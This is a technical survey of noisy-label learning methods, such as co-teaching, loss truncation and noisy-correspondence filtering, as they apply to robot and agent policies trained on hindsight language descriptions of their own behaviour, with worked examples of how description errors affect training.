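# Noisy-label learning methods for policies trained on after-the-fact descriptions of behaviour

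## How agents learn from descriptions of what they did, and how a description can be wrong

Hindsight language relabelling trains an agent to follow instructions without demonstrations of the tasks or scores for the agent's attempts. After the agent tries something, a teacher, human or model, describes what it did, and the agent trains to act that way when given that description as an instruction. If a robot is asked for the cup and knocks over the jug, it has failed the task, but its attempt is still a correct example of "knock over the jug". The method is attractive mostly because nearly anyone can watch a video and describe it, whereas demonstrating a task takes somebody who can operate the robot, and writing a reward function takes somebody who can state the goal in code.

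Some of the descriptions will be wrong. People who train image classifiers on cheaply collected labels have long had the same problem, and the field of noisy-label learning grew out of it. Its methods identify bad examples, then drop them, give them less weight or correct them. How well these methods work on descriptions of behaviour depends on how training uses the descriptions and what kinds of mistakes teachers make.

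### One training episode

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents the simplest version of the scheme, a protocol called ILIAD. An episode starts with a request $d^*$, such as "go to the kitchen", and a starting state $s_1$. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, d)$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that takes the current state and an instruction and returns a probability for each possible action. The agent acts on the request for up to $H$ steps, producing a trajectory $e = (s_1, a_1, s_2, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$. The teacher looks at the trajectory and returns a description $\hat d$, which the paper models as a random draw from a fixed distribution $P_T(d \mid e)$. This description is the only feedback the agent receives. The formalism includes a reward function, but only the experimenters use it, to measure success.

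In one navigation episode, the agent was asked to enter a house, follow the hall and stop outside the bathroom. It did not yet understand language and went somewhere else. The teacher described the path it had taken as a walk through the living room towards the pool table, ending in a doorway, and that became the training example.

ILIAD leaves open what the agent does with the description. ADEL, the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues built for it, adds the trajectory and its description to a growing store $B$ and then does ordinary maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the stored actions most probable given the stored descriptions:

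$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\theta'} \sum_{(e,\hat d)\in B}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in e} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s, \hat d)$$

The request influenced which trajectory the agent produced, but $\hat d$, a description written afterwards to fit that trajectory, replaces it in the training data.

An untrained agent mostly produces nonsense, and descriptions of nonsense teach it little about sensible requests. ADEL therefore draws each trajectory from a mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on an exploration policy that ignores the request and weight $1-\lambda$ on the agent's own policy, and shrinks $\lambda$ towards zero during training. Without the exploration policy, validation success was 0.0% on navigation and 0.2% on a second task, editing words by writing regular expressions. When $\lambda$ started at 0.5, success was 32.0% on navigation and 88.0% on word editing.

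On held-out test requests in navigation, ADEL reached a success rate of 31.9%. An imitation learner that received the correct action in every state it visited reached 32.0%, and the better of two reinforcement learners reached 20.5%. In word editing, the success rates were 89.0%, 93.0% and zero, respectively. However, ADEL needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach 30% validation success in navigation, while the imitation learner needed about 45,000 demonstrations.

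The derivation behind ADEL has one step where the teacher's accuracy comes in. The agent wants the distribution of trajectories that fulfil a request, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P^*(e \mid s_1, d) \ \propto\ P^*(e \mid s_1)\,P^*(d \mid e)\ \approx\ P^*(e \mid s_1)\,P_T(d \mid e)$$

Here $P^*(d \mid e)$ is the probability that $d$ would be a valid request for trajectory $e$. The last step approximates it with the actual teacher's distribution, and every description error comes from this approximation. ADEL's convergence theorem assumes the two distributions are equal.

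The teachers in the experiments were language models trained on human-written requests, and they were weak enough that Nguyen and colleagues had to supplement them. If a trajectory was close to the ideal one, the teacher returned a human-written request. Otherwise, it generated several candidate descriptions and kept those that a second model could follow to produce a similar trajectory. The candidates also included an empty string, so the teacher could give no description. The scheme therefore already filtered descriptions inside the teacher, before the agent received them.

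Relabelling behaviour in hindsight predates its use with language. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, noticed that a robot arm that misses its target has still reached some position, and that the episode can be replayed as if that position had been the goal, because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the physics. Their goals were coordinates, so a program could read off the achieved goal without error. Descriptions in language can't be read off this way, so *ACTRCE* (2019) used a teacher who gave hindsight advice in natural language. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, instead trained an instruction generator on the agent's own successes and used it to relabel the failures. Lynch and Sermanet (2021), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, paired hindsight instructions with under 1% of a body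 of robot "play", which a human operator had produced by controlling the robot. ILIAD (2021) learned without rewards, while *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) kept rewards and had an expert supply the instructions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied the idea to text by rewriting instructions to fit a language model's answers. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, analysed the reward-free setting mathematically. More recent work uses a large pretrained model as the teacher. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, have one watch videos of a robot's failed attempts, and *AgentHER* (2026) relabels the failed runs of language-model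 agents.

### What a wrong description spoils

In classification, an example is an input $x$ (such as a photograph) with a label $y$, and training lowers $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the photograph shows a cat and the label is "dog", the error is in the target $y$, and training pushes the network to output something false.

Hindsight relabelling lowers $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat d)$ instead. The description is now an input, and the targets are the actions the agent actually took. A wrong description therefore damages the link between words and behaviour but leaves the motor data intact. Suppose a robot opens the left drawer and the teacher writes "open the right drawer". A policy trained on this pair (one trajectory with one description) still learns how to bring a gripper to a handle and pull, but it learns to open the left drawer when told to open the right one.

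Deleting a pair with a wrong description can therefore also remove a useful example of behaviour. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much this can harm a policy, although they used human demonstrations labelled with instructions rather than an agent's own relabelled attempts. They assigned a wrong instruction to 30% of the demonstrations, ran an automatic audit, and either deleted the flagged pairs or replaced their instructions. The policy succeeded at placing objects 40% of the time after deletion, 65% after correction, and 50% with no cleaning, so for this skill deletion did worse than leaving the errors in. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts (8, 13 and 10 successes), so the exact gaps are unreliable. But the direction makes sense because placing takes fine control, and each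 deleted trajectory was a valid example of it.

Intact motor data can be useless for training if the descriptions no longer match the behaviour at all. Xu and colleagues trained a robot policy on the task "close the microwave", using relabelled failures alongside reinforcement learning, and success rose from 0% to 94%. They then shuffled the hindsight instructions between groups of attempts but left everything else unchanged, including the trajectories and the scores that determine how strongly the algorithm reinforces each one. Success fell back to 0%. The experiment covered a single task with rewards in the loop, and wholesale shuffling is close to the most extreme description error possible, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of a 20% error rate. It does show that the policy's skill at the task depended on the pairing of words and behaviour, not merely on extra training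 data.

Methods from classification can still work if we treat the trajectory as the input and the description as the label, which makes the task a classification problem with noisy labels. The audit by Holk and colleagues takes this approach, comparing each trajectory with similar ones to estimate which instruction fits best. It needs a fixed list of possible instructions, with several trajectories for each, which a teacher who writes freely doesn't supply.

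The alternative is to leave the pair unchanged and measure how badly the policy predicts the actions given the description. This works with free-form language, but only if the policy uses the language. When the scene makes the task obvious, such as when there is one object on the table and one thing to do with it, a policy can predict the actions from the image and almost ignore the words, so a false description hardly raises the loss.

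### Kinds of error

A description is false if the trajectory doesn't support it. *AgentHER* provides a usable test, which is whether the observations support every factual claim the description implies. The error rate is the share of pairs whose description is false, and the local error rate is that share within one kind of situation, such as one task or one camera angle.

A description can be correct even when the behaviour is clumsy. If a robot bumps the left handle twice before getting the drawer open, "open the left drawer" is still a true description, though training on it will teach some bumping. Holk and colleagues make the same distinction. In the mismatches they study, the behaviour is coherent but the instruction is wrong, so such pairs can get past filters that look for poor execution.

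False descriptions are harder to distinguish from poor behaviour when the robot does very little. If the gripper hovers over a mug without touching it, a teacher with no way to decline will tend to produce an instruction anyway, perhaps "pick up the mug". That description is false, however little the robot did. Xu and colleagues let their teacher answer "Nothing" in such cases and tell it to check for visible contact first. When they removed the "Nothing" option, idle attempts entered training as successes and the policy learned more slowly.

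A description can also fit the result of an action but misstate the action itself. In the word-editing task of Nguyen and colleagues, an agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec" with an expression that replaces every n with c. The teacher sees only the two words, so it might just as well write "replace the last letter with c". Training on that description would teach the agent to associate it with the wrong expression. Nguyen and colleagues therefore showed the teacher several words edited by the same expression. A change from "now" to "cow", for example, rules out the last-letter description.

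False descriptions can be random, confusable or systematic. A random error is independent of the trajectory. For example, a bug that shifts some lines in a log might pair a video of the robot pushing a block with "close the oven". A confusable error describes a similar behaviour, such as "place the bottle in the box" when the robot only picks the bottle up. A systematic error is the same mistake made every time, or nearly every time, a given behaviour or situation comes up. For example, a teacher whose camera faces the robot might name left and right from the camera's side. These categories overlap. Swapping left and right is confusable in its wording, but if it happens every time it is also systematic, and that regularity causes most of the harm.

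Holk and colleagues injected versions of all three kinds of error. In their real-robot data, they assigned wrong instructions uniformly at random. In simulation, they picked trajectories close to those of another task and gave them that task's instruction. Separately, also in simulation, they imitated systematic annotation mistakes by splitting each task's demonstrations into five clusters and changing a fixed fraction of the labels in one cluster. This is milder than having a teacher who is wrong every time, because some labels in the cluster may still be correct.

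Descriptions can also be partly wrong. Cideron and colleagues swapped single attributes, so that "blue" might become "green" while the object's size, shade and type stayed correct, and their agent tolerated a good deal of this noise. With four attributes and a 20% chance of swapping each, only about 41% of descriptions are entirely correct. The error rate per description is therefore about 59%, even though four in five attribute words are still correct.

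A description with an omission is true but leaves out whatever distinguishes the trajectory from others, as when the teacher writes "open the drawer" and the cabinet has two. The error rate doesn't count omissions, and the policy learns to open one drawer or the other. Xu and colleagues list overly generic instructions, along with incorrect ones, as a source of noise. Their own prompt could produce them, since it asks for short, generic object names without brand or material prefixes, and "bowl" may not identify the right object in a scene with two bowls.

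### A running example

For example, a tabletop robot might have 1,000 trajectories, 100 for each of ten tasks. Two of the tasks are "open the left drawer" and "open the right drawer", and the other eight don't involve left or right. The robot performed every trajectory competently, but the descriptions can be wrong in one of three ways.

| | False descriptions | Overall error rate | Highest local error rate | What the policy does on "open the left drawer" |
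|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: descriptions swapped at random | 300 | 30% | about 30%, the same everywhere | Usually opens the left drawer |
| Case B: left and right always exchanged | 200 | 20% | 100%, in the two drawer tasks | Opens the right drawer |
| Case C: every description wrong in one of five camera positions | 200 | 20% | 100%, in that camera position | Opens the left drawer from four positions and does another task from the fifth |

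In Case A, roughly 100 pairs are labelled "open the left drawer". The robot opens the left drawer in about 70 of them, and the other 30 are spread over nine other tasks, with three or four pairs for each. A policy trained by maximum likelihood reproduces those proportions, so it will sometimes start the wrong task if it samples its actions, but will do the right one if it chooses the most probable behaviour. The policy still learns the correct meaning of every word, but slightly less strongly than it would from correct labels.

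Case B has fewer errors but a worse outcome. The policy learns "open" and "drawer" correctly but swaps the meanings of "left" and "right". It learns the swapped meanings with full confidence because all 200 drawer pairs are consistent with one another and nothing in the other 800 pairs could contradict them.

The outcome in Case C depends on whether the policy can tell where the camera is. Suppose the five camera positions are equally common within each task, and that from the fifth position the teacher always shuffles the ten task names in the same way, for example calling the left drawer the right one. If the policy gets its images from the same camera, it can tell the positions apart and will learn the correct meanings of the descriptions for four positions and wrong meanings, across all ten tasks, for the fifth. The table shows this version. If the policy can't tell where the camera is,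 each description has 80 true pairs and 20 false ones, and the policy learns the correct meaning, much as in Case A, although the 20 false pairs now all involve the same wrong task.

In Case C, each of the ten tasks has an error rate of 20%, so checking task by task would not reveal that all the errors come from a single camera position.

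## Choosing pairs by their training loss: small-loss selection, co-teaching and loss truncation

The easiest way to look for wrong descriptions is to use the training loss, which the model already computes for every example. If wrongly labelled examples usually have higher losses than correctly labelled ones, dropping the examples with the highest losses will mostly remove errors. This needs no second teacher and no trusted set (a small collection of pairs that somebody has checked independently). Researchers developed the idea on image classifiers and text generators, where it worked well enough to be an obvious thing to try on hindsight descriptions. It is harder to apply to policies, because most of a policy's loss has nothing to do with the description.

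### Why networks fit correct labels first

A large neural network can eventually fit any set of labels, even random ones. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and only later memorise the exceptions. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han, Yao and colleagues trained image classifiers on corrupted labels in the ordinary way. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose to a high level in the early epochs (passes through the training data), then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

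Correct pairs tend to have lower losses because their labels are consistent with one another. Among the pairs labelled "open the left drawer" in Case A of the running example, the 70 correct ones all move the network's parameters in the same direction, while the 30 wrong ones move them in nine directions, one for each of the other tasks. A network that has learned only these overall proportions gives the left drawer a probability of 0.7 and each of the other tasks about 0.033. If the task is treated as a single choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the pair's actual task. This is about 0.36 for a correct pair and 3.4 for a wrong one, so almost any cutoff between those values would separate them.

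The gap closes with more training, because the network begins to predict each of the 30 wrong pairs from accidental details that identify it, such as a shadow on the table. Selection therefore has to happen before the network memorises the errors.

Small-loss selection also requires the labelling errors to be inconsistent. In Case B, the teacher always swaps left and right, so the loss on the wrong pairs falls as fast as the loss on correct ones. Small-loss selection would keep all the wrong pairs, because it is reliable only where the correct label is the most common one in each kind of situation.

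### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

The basic algorithm uses one network:

1. Take a mini-batch of examples and compute the loss of each.
2. Keep a fixed share of them, those with the smallest losses.
3. Update the network on the examples it kept, and go on to the next mini-batch.

The weakness is that the network selects its own training examples. If it selects a wrongly labelled example early on, training lowers that example's loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again.

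Co-teaching uses two networks to weaken this loop:

1. Start two networks, $f$ and $g$, with the same architecture but different random parameters.
2. In each mini-batch, let each network pick the share $R(T)$ of examples with the smallest losses under its own parameters.
3. Update $f$ on the examples that $g$ picked, and $g$ on the examples that $f$ picked.
4. After each epoch $T$, reduce the share kept according to

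$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of examples that the networks eventually drop, and $T_k$ is the number of epochs they take to reach it. Han and colleagues set $T_k$ to 10 and $\tau$ to the true share of wrong labels. With 45% wrong labels and mini-batches of 128, each network starts by using all the examples in a batch, then keeps about 99 after five epochs and about 70 from the tenth epoch on. Dropping few examples early is safe because the networks haven't memorised much yet, and their losses aren't informative yet either.

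The exchange helps because networks that start from different parameters make different mistakes. A bad example that $f$ selects goes to $g$, which may well assign it a high loss the next time it comes up.

The original experiments were all in image classification. Han and colleagues used random and pairwise flips to corrupt the labels of MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs, with ten and 100 classes). Random flips changed a label to any other class with equal probability. Pairwise flips changed a given class's label to the same other class every time, which imitates annotators who confuse similar things. The table gives test accuracy. The version of MentorNet used here is small-loss selection with one network.

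| Images | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50%, random | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 45%, pairwise | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45%, pairwise | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, random | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45%, pairwise | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

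For random flips, most of the gain comes from selection itself, and the second network adds one to three points. For pairwise flips, the second network matters much more on ten classes, but nothing helps much on 100 classes.

The same arithmetic as in Case A explains why pairwise flips are harder. With 50% random flips over ten classes, a network that has learned only the proportions has a loss of about 0.69 on a correct label and 2.9 on a wrong one. With 45% pairwise flips, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so a little ordinary variation between images is enough to mix up correct and wrong labels. Above 50% pairwise flips, the wrong class outnumbers the right one, and no method can recover the correct labels without outside information. A teacher's confusable errors resemble pairwise flips, so the pairwise rows better indicate the effect of a real teacher's mistakes.

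At a low error rate of 20% random flips, co-teaching also did worse than a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. Co-teaching scored 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on CIFAR-100, against 84.6% and 61.9% for the other method.

All of these co-teaching results used the true error rate, which nobody knows for a new teacher. Han and colleagues also tried other values of $\tau$ on MNIST with 45% pairwise flips. Accuracy was 66.7% when they dropped half as many examples as there were errors, 87.6% when they dropped exactly as many, 97.9% with 1.25 times as many, and 69.5% with 1.5 times as many. So dropping somewhat more examples than there were errors helped, up to a point. This is less attractive for policies, where every dropped pair is also a lost example of how to move.

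### Loss truncation for generated text

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, extended the idea from classification to text generation. Their main task was writing news headlines, and their bad examples were headlines containing facts that the article doesn't mention. If a training headline ends in "Thursday" but the article gives no day, a model that learns to give this headline a high probability has to learn to invent days.

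"Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation" classified 300 headlines from the Gigaword dataset by hand and found that 35% needed facts from outside the article. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the article, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed outside facts. The loss therefore separated the errors fairly well, and these were real errors in the dataset rather than injected ones.

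The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss. Kang and Hashimoto call this hotstarting.
2. Keep a histogram of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and use it to estimate the $1-c$ quantile, which is the value that a share $c$ of the losses exceed. Update the estimate every 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above the current estimate to zero, so that it has no effect on the parameters.

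Unlike co-teaching, loss truncation uses a single model and a cutoff that carries over from batch to batch, so it drops more examples from a batch that happens to contain many bad ones. The hotstart also lets the model learn fluency from headlines that are well written but false, such as one with an invented day, before truncation begins. A policy could similarly learn motor control from every trajectory, including falsely described ones, before training starts to drop pairs. This might recover some of what was lost by deleting pairs in the experiment by Holk and colleagues.

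The theoretical case for truncation starts from a defect of the log loss, which has no upper limit. A single reference to which the model gives zero probability makes the total loss infinite, so a few invalid references can distort the whole model. Kang and Hashimoto would prefer to minimise the total variation distance, which measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from the reference text and can't exceed 1. It is hard to optimise directly, but they prove that

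$$\left|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}\right|_{TV}^2 \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference texts, $p_t$ is what remains of it after removing a share $c$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity that the log loss minimises. Suppose a model reproduces 80% of the references perfectly and gives the other 20% zero probability. Its true distance is 0.2. The usual bound, without truncation, is infinite, while the truncated bound with $c = 0.2$ is about 0.66, which is loose but at least usable.

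The inequality holds for any share $c$ and any choice of which examples to remove, so it does not support the assumption that the examples with the highest losses are the false ones. The evidence for that assumption comes from the 300 headlines.

In the main experiment, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. Since only about 35% of headlines were bad, at least a quarter of the dataset was valid but above the cutoff. Compared with ordinary training, truncated training raised a quality score based on human judgements from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. For factual accuracy, they also discarded all but the most probable of the model's outputs. Raters gave the remaining outputs 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best standard way of generating from the ordinary model and 3.63 for the human headlines. Part of that gain may come from discarding outputs rather than from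 truncated training.

Later tests were less favourable. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, applied loss truncation to five datasets for summarising and simplifying text, and measured the share of outputs that contained a name, date, number or medical condition missing from the source. Truncation cut this share from 35.7% to 4.6% on one medical dataset, and from 69.3% to 42.7% on Cochrane, a collection of medical abstracts with expert summaries. On XSum, a set of BBC news stories with one-line summaries, the share fell only from 76.9% to 72.6%.

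They then compared the losses of faithful and unfaithful training examples. Before fine-tuning, the losses did not differ significantly. After one epoch, the unfaithful examples had higher losses on average (0.651 against 0.437 on Cochrane, 0.049 against 0.043 on XSum), but the two distributions overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly.

Most of the words in an unfaithful summary are normal, and they largely determine its loss. On Cochrane, the unsupported names and numbers in unfaithful summaries had an average loss of 1.59, compared with 0.33 for the supported ones in the same summaries, but names and numbers make up only a few words of each summary. When Flores and Cohan computed the cutoff from names and numbers alone, the rate of unsupported output on Cochrane fell further, from 42.7% to 20.6%. It rose slightly on three of the other datasets, including XSum, where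 the supported names already had the higher loss. The figures come from single runs, and on Cochrane the overlap with the reference summaries also fell a lot.

### The loss of a pair

For a policy, the natural equivalent is the average loss over the steps of a trajectory. If trajectory $e$ has $H$ steps and the teacher's description is $\hat d$, the loss of the pair is

$$\ell(e, \hat d) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat d)$$

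Averaging the loss over a trajectory is better than summing it, because a sum would make the longest trajectories look the most suspicious. But averaging doesn't solve the problem that Flores and Cohan found, and that problem is probably worse in policies. Opening a drawer takes many small movements, and most of them can be predicted from the last camera image regardless of the description. The description only matters at a few points, such as when the arm turns towards one drawer or the other.

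For example, a trajectory might have 50 steps, of which only two depend on the description. At each of the other 48, the policy's loss is 0.2, so it gave the action taken a probability of about 0.82. If the description is right, the loss at each of the two steps is 0.1 and the average over the trajectory is 0.196. If the description is wrong, the policy favours other actions at those two steps, so the loss at each is 3.0 and the average rises to 0.312.

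A second robot run is jerky but correctly described. The policy predicts its ordinary steps less well, with a loss of 0.35 each (a probability of about 0.70), but gets the two decisive steps right, so the average loss is 0.34. Small-loss selection and loss truncation would both drop this pair before the wrongly described one.

Even slight jerkiness can cause this, because the false description adds only 0.116 to the average loss, and an extra 0.12 per ordinary step is enough to hide it. Slow, hesitant or unusual movements could cause a difference of that size, as could a rare object that is hard to grasp. A filter based on the raw loss would then mostly select for smooth and common behaviour. The average quality of the remaining data might even improve, which would make the failure hard to notice. Trajectories from the agent itself introduce a further bias, since a policy tends to predict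 its own habits well however they are described.

### Subtracting the loss of a policy that sees no description

The part of the loss that comes from jerky movement is there with or without a description, so it can be measured separately and removed. Train a second policy $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ on the same trajectories without giving it any descriptions, let $\ell_0(e)$ be its average loss on a trajectory, and rank the pairs by

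$$\Delta(e, \hat d) = \ell(e,\hat d) - \ell_0(e) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat d)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A negative value means the description made the actions easier to predict, and a positive value means the policy would have predicted them better without it.

Suppose each decisive step in the example is a choice between two equally common options, such as the left or right drawer at one step and pulling or pushing at the next. Without a description, the second policy can only guess, so its loss at each of these steps is about 0.7. On the ordinary steps it does as well as the first policy.

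| Trajectory | Loss of the pair | Loss without a description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, rightly described | 0.196 | 0.220 | −0.024 |
| Smooth, wrongly described | 0.312 | 0.220 | +0.092 |
| Jerky, rightly described | 0.340 | 0.364 | −0.024 |

The two correct pairs now have the same score, and the wrong one is clearly the worst. A description that leaves out a detail would score in between. If the teacher writes only "move the drawer", the description doesn't help at either step, so the difference is zero.

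The correction assumes that the two policies are equally good at ordinary movement, so they should have the same architecture and the same amount of training. One network could also serve as both policies if its description is left blank in some of the training batches.

A more serious limit is that the correction works only if the policy uses the language. *APT* (2026), a study of how robot policies learn to ignore instructions, bounds the benefit of reading the instruction. Let $\epsilon$ be the most uncertainty about the instruction that can remain once the policy has seen the camera image. Then the best policy that sees only images has a loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. If every scene in the training data makes the task obvious, $\epsilon$ is close to zero. *APT* also argues that gradient descent tends towards the image-only solution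 on such data, because it is simpler. The two losses in the table would then be almost equal for every pair, right or wrong, and the difference would be noise. The correction therefore needs scenes in which several tasks are possible.

Subtracting the policy's loss without the description from its loss with the description doesn't help with Case B either. A policy that has learned the swapped meanings of "left" and "right" predicts the actions better with the false description than without it, so the difference is as negative as it is for a true description.

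*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses a similar difference to make a vision-language model rely on the image, rather than to find wrong labels. It ranks training examples by how much the image lowers the loss on the answer, keeps the top share, and then trains only on the words that benefit most. Selecting individual words is a good idea for policies too, and would mean computing the loss only at the steps where the description changes the prediction.

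Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026), in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*, address a problem closer to that of wrong descriptions. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into data along a path, with a label as an extra input, so a wrong label corrupts an input but leaves the target intact, as in hindsight relabelling. They show that the error under a wrong label is the error under the right label plus the difference between the network's two predictions. A large error can therefore mean either a wrong label or a difficult example. To distinguish them, they recompute the error under every other label and check whether one fits better. They report better results than standard training and other robust methods on image datasets with injected and real label errors, but they didn't test policies.

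The same comparison would work in the drawer example. The wrongly described trajectory has a loss of 0.196 under the correct description and 0.312 under its original one, and the ordinary steps cancel out. The comparison also suggests the correct description. Free-form language has no list of labels to try, but one could borrow descriptions from other trajectories in the same scene. Some of these would also be true ("pull the handle" for "open the drawer"), so a lower loss under an alternative wouldn't prove that the original was false.

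Zhang and colleagues already do something similar when they relabel the outputs of language models. Their contrastive loss raises the probability of an output given its own relabelled instruction and lowers it given the other instructions. However, they train on every relabelled example and treat its instruction as correct, so their method doesn't identify wrong instructions.

### Mismatched images and captions

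Matching images with captions is the nearest well-studied problem in which the label is free text. *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching* (Huang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term noisy correspondence for mismatched image-text pairs, which are common in web data. Captions don't fall into classes, so methods that rely on how often one class is mislabelled as another don't apply.

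Their method adapts co-teaching. Two networks first train on all the data for a while. Each network then computes the loss of every pair at every epoch and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. Pairs that more probably belong to the curve with the lower mean count as clean and the rest as noisy, so the method doesn't need to know the error rate. The networks then swap splits. The method keeps the noisy pairs, which co-teaching would discard, but replaces their labels with the networks' estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well each pair matches. This estimate sets how strongly training pulls the pair together.

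Huang and colleagues shuffled some of the captions in Flickr30K, a set of 31,000 photographs, and measured how often the top-ranked caption for a test image was correct. With 20% of captions shuffled, their method scored 75.0% and the best ordinary method 63.0%. With 50% shuffled, the scores were 72.9% and 36.9%. Their method probably roughly matches perfect filtering. In the 50% condition, the underlying matching model reached 69.8% when trained only on the unshuffled pairs. Huang's method scored about three points higher, but it also averages two networks at test time, and it was already about two points ahead of the single model when no captions were shuffled.

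Randomly shuffled captions are easy to detect because a caption from one image rarely looks plausible with another. On 150,000 captioned web images, where an estimated 3% to 20% of pairs are naturally mismatched, the gain over the best ordinary method was 4.5 points for finding captions and 5.4 points for finding images.

Results may also be worse with policies, because the loss that Huang and colleagues use for selection compares each pair with mismatched ones, and a policy's loss doesn't. Their loss is high only if the image is about as similar to other captions as to its own, or the caption is about as similar to other images. An unusual photograph therefore doesn't automatically have a high loss, whereas a jerky trajectory does for a policy.

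More recent methods mostly refine the split between clean and noisy pairs. *PCSR* (2025) divides pairs into clean, refinable and ambiguous ones, gives the images in refinable pairs different texts, and trains on the ambiguous pairs with a more tolerant loss. *ReCon* (2025) uses relations among the images and among the texts, as well as between each image and its own text. *Robust Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval with Noisy Correspondence* (2026) sorts pairs of satellite or aerial images and texts into clean, ambiguous and noisy ones, and moves from easy pairs to hard ones during training. A difficult but correct pair should end up in the ambiguous category, which two-way splits lack.

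*Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) stops pulling an image and a text together once they are close enough, which limits the damage a false pair can do without splitting the data. When 60% of the pairs were mismatched, it raised the share of correct top-ranked results by 9 to 15 points on Flickr30K and COCO, another set of captioned photographs.

### Demonstrations with bad actions

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) applies co-teaching to imitation learning from a mix of expert and poor demonstrators. The demonstrations have no instructions or descriptions, so the errors are in the actions.

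Their method, RIL-Co, builds on adversarial imitation. A classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, and the agent learns by reinforcement to behave in ways that the classifier takes for demonstrations. If some of the demonstrations are bad, the agent will copy those as well. RIL-Co therefore changes what the classifier learns from:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and give each half to one of two classifiers.
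2. Let each classifier find the samples in its own half that look least like expert behaviour.
3. Give those samples to the other classifier as additional examples of what not to imitate.
4. Train the agent with rewards from one of the classifiers, collect new behaviour, and repeat.

Tangkaratt and colleagues call this co-pseudo-labelling. It works together with a symmetric loss, meaning one where the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same constant. They prove that the classifier's expected loss on the noisy data then equals

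$$\bigl(\alpha - \kappa(1-\lambda)\bigr)\cdot(\text{its expected loss at telling experts from non-experts}) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha$ is the expert share of the demonstrations, $\kappa$ is the expert share of the agent's current behaviour, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the samples from step 3. As long as the factor in front is positive, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best one for separating experts from non-experts. Without the extra samples ($\lambda = 0$), the factor turns negative once the agent is better than the average demonstration. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it stays positive throughout, provided that more than half of the demonstrations are expert. The proof assumes perfect samples of non-expert behaviour, which step 3 can only approximate.

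Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated walking and running robots. They mixed 10,000 expert state-action samples from a well-trained policy with up to 7,500 samples from five weaker ones, for a true error rate of up to 43%. Over five runs per condition, RIL-Co outperformed all the other methods when the error rate was 20% or more, and its agents still learned to move well at 43%. Ordinary adversarial imitation tended to do better with clean demonstrations. Removing either the symmetric loss or the exchange between classifiers made RIL-Co's results worse.

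This shows that co-teaching can work for control as well as for images. But RIL-Co would be unsuitable for hindsight data, because it identifies behaviour that an expert wouldn't produce and trains the agent to avoid it, while hindsight relabelling depends on keeping that behaviour and describing it correctly. RIL-Co also classifies single state-action samples without any language input, so it wouldn't filter out a smooth trajectory with a false description.

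### No direct trial so far

No published study appears to have trained a policy on hindsight descriptions using small-loss selection or co-teaching. The most similar robot experiments choose their data in other ways. Xu and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' method to robots as a baseline. The baseline policy imitated each relabelled trajectory, using the contrastive loss but not selecting trajectories by loss.

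*CoachSI* (2026) filters by task success instead of loss. A language model coaches a robot through a task with a series of short instructions, and the system keeps only the successful attempts. It then replaces the coaching instructions with the original task instruction and fine-tunes on the result. The new instruction is true as long as the success check is right, so there are few false descriptions for a loss-based filter to remove. However, the system discards every failed attempt, along with anything a teacher could have said about it.

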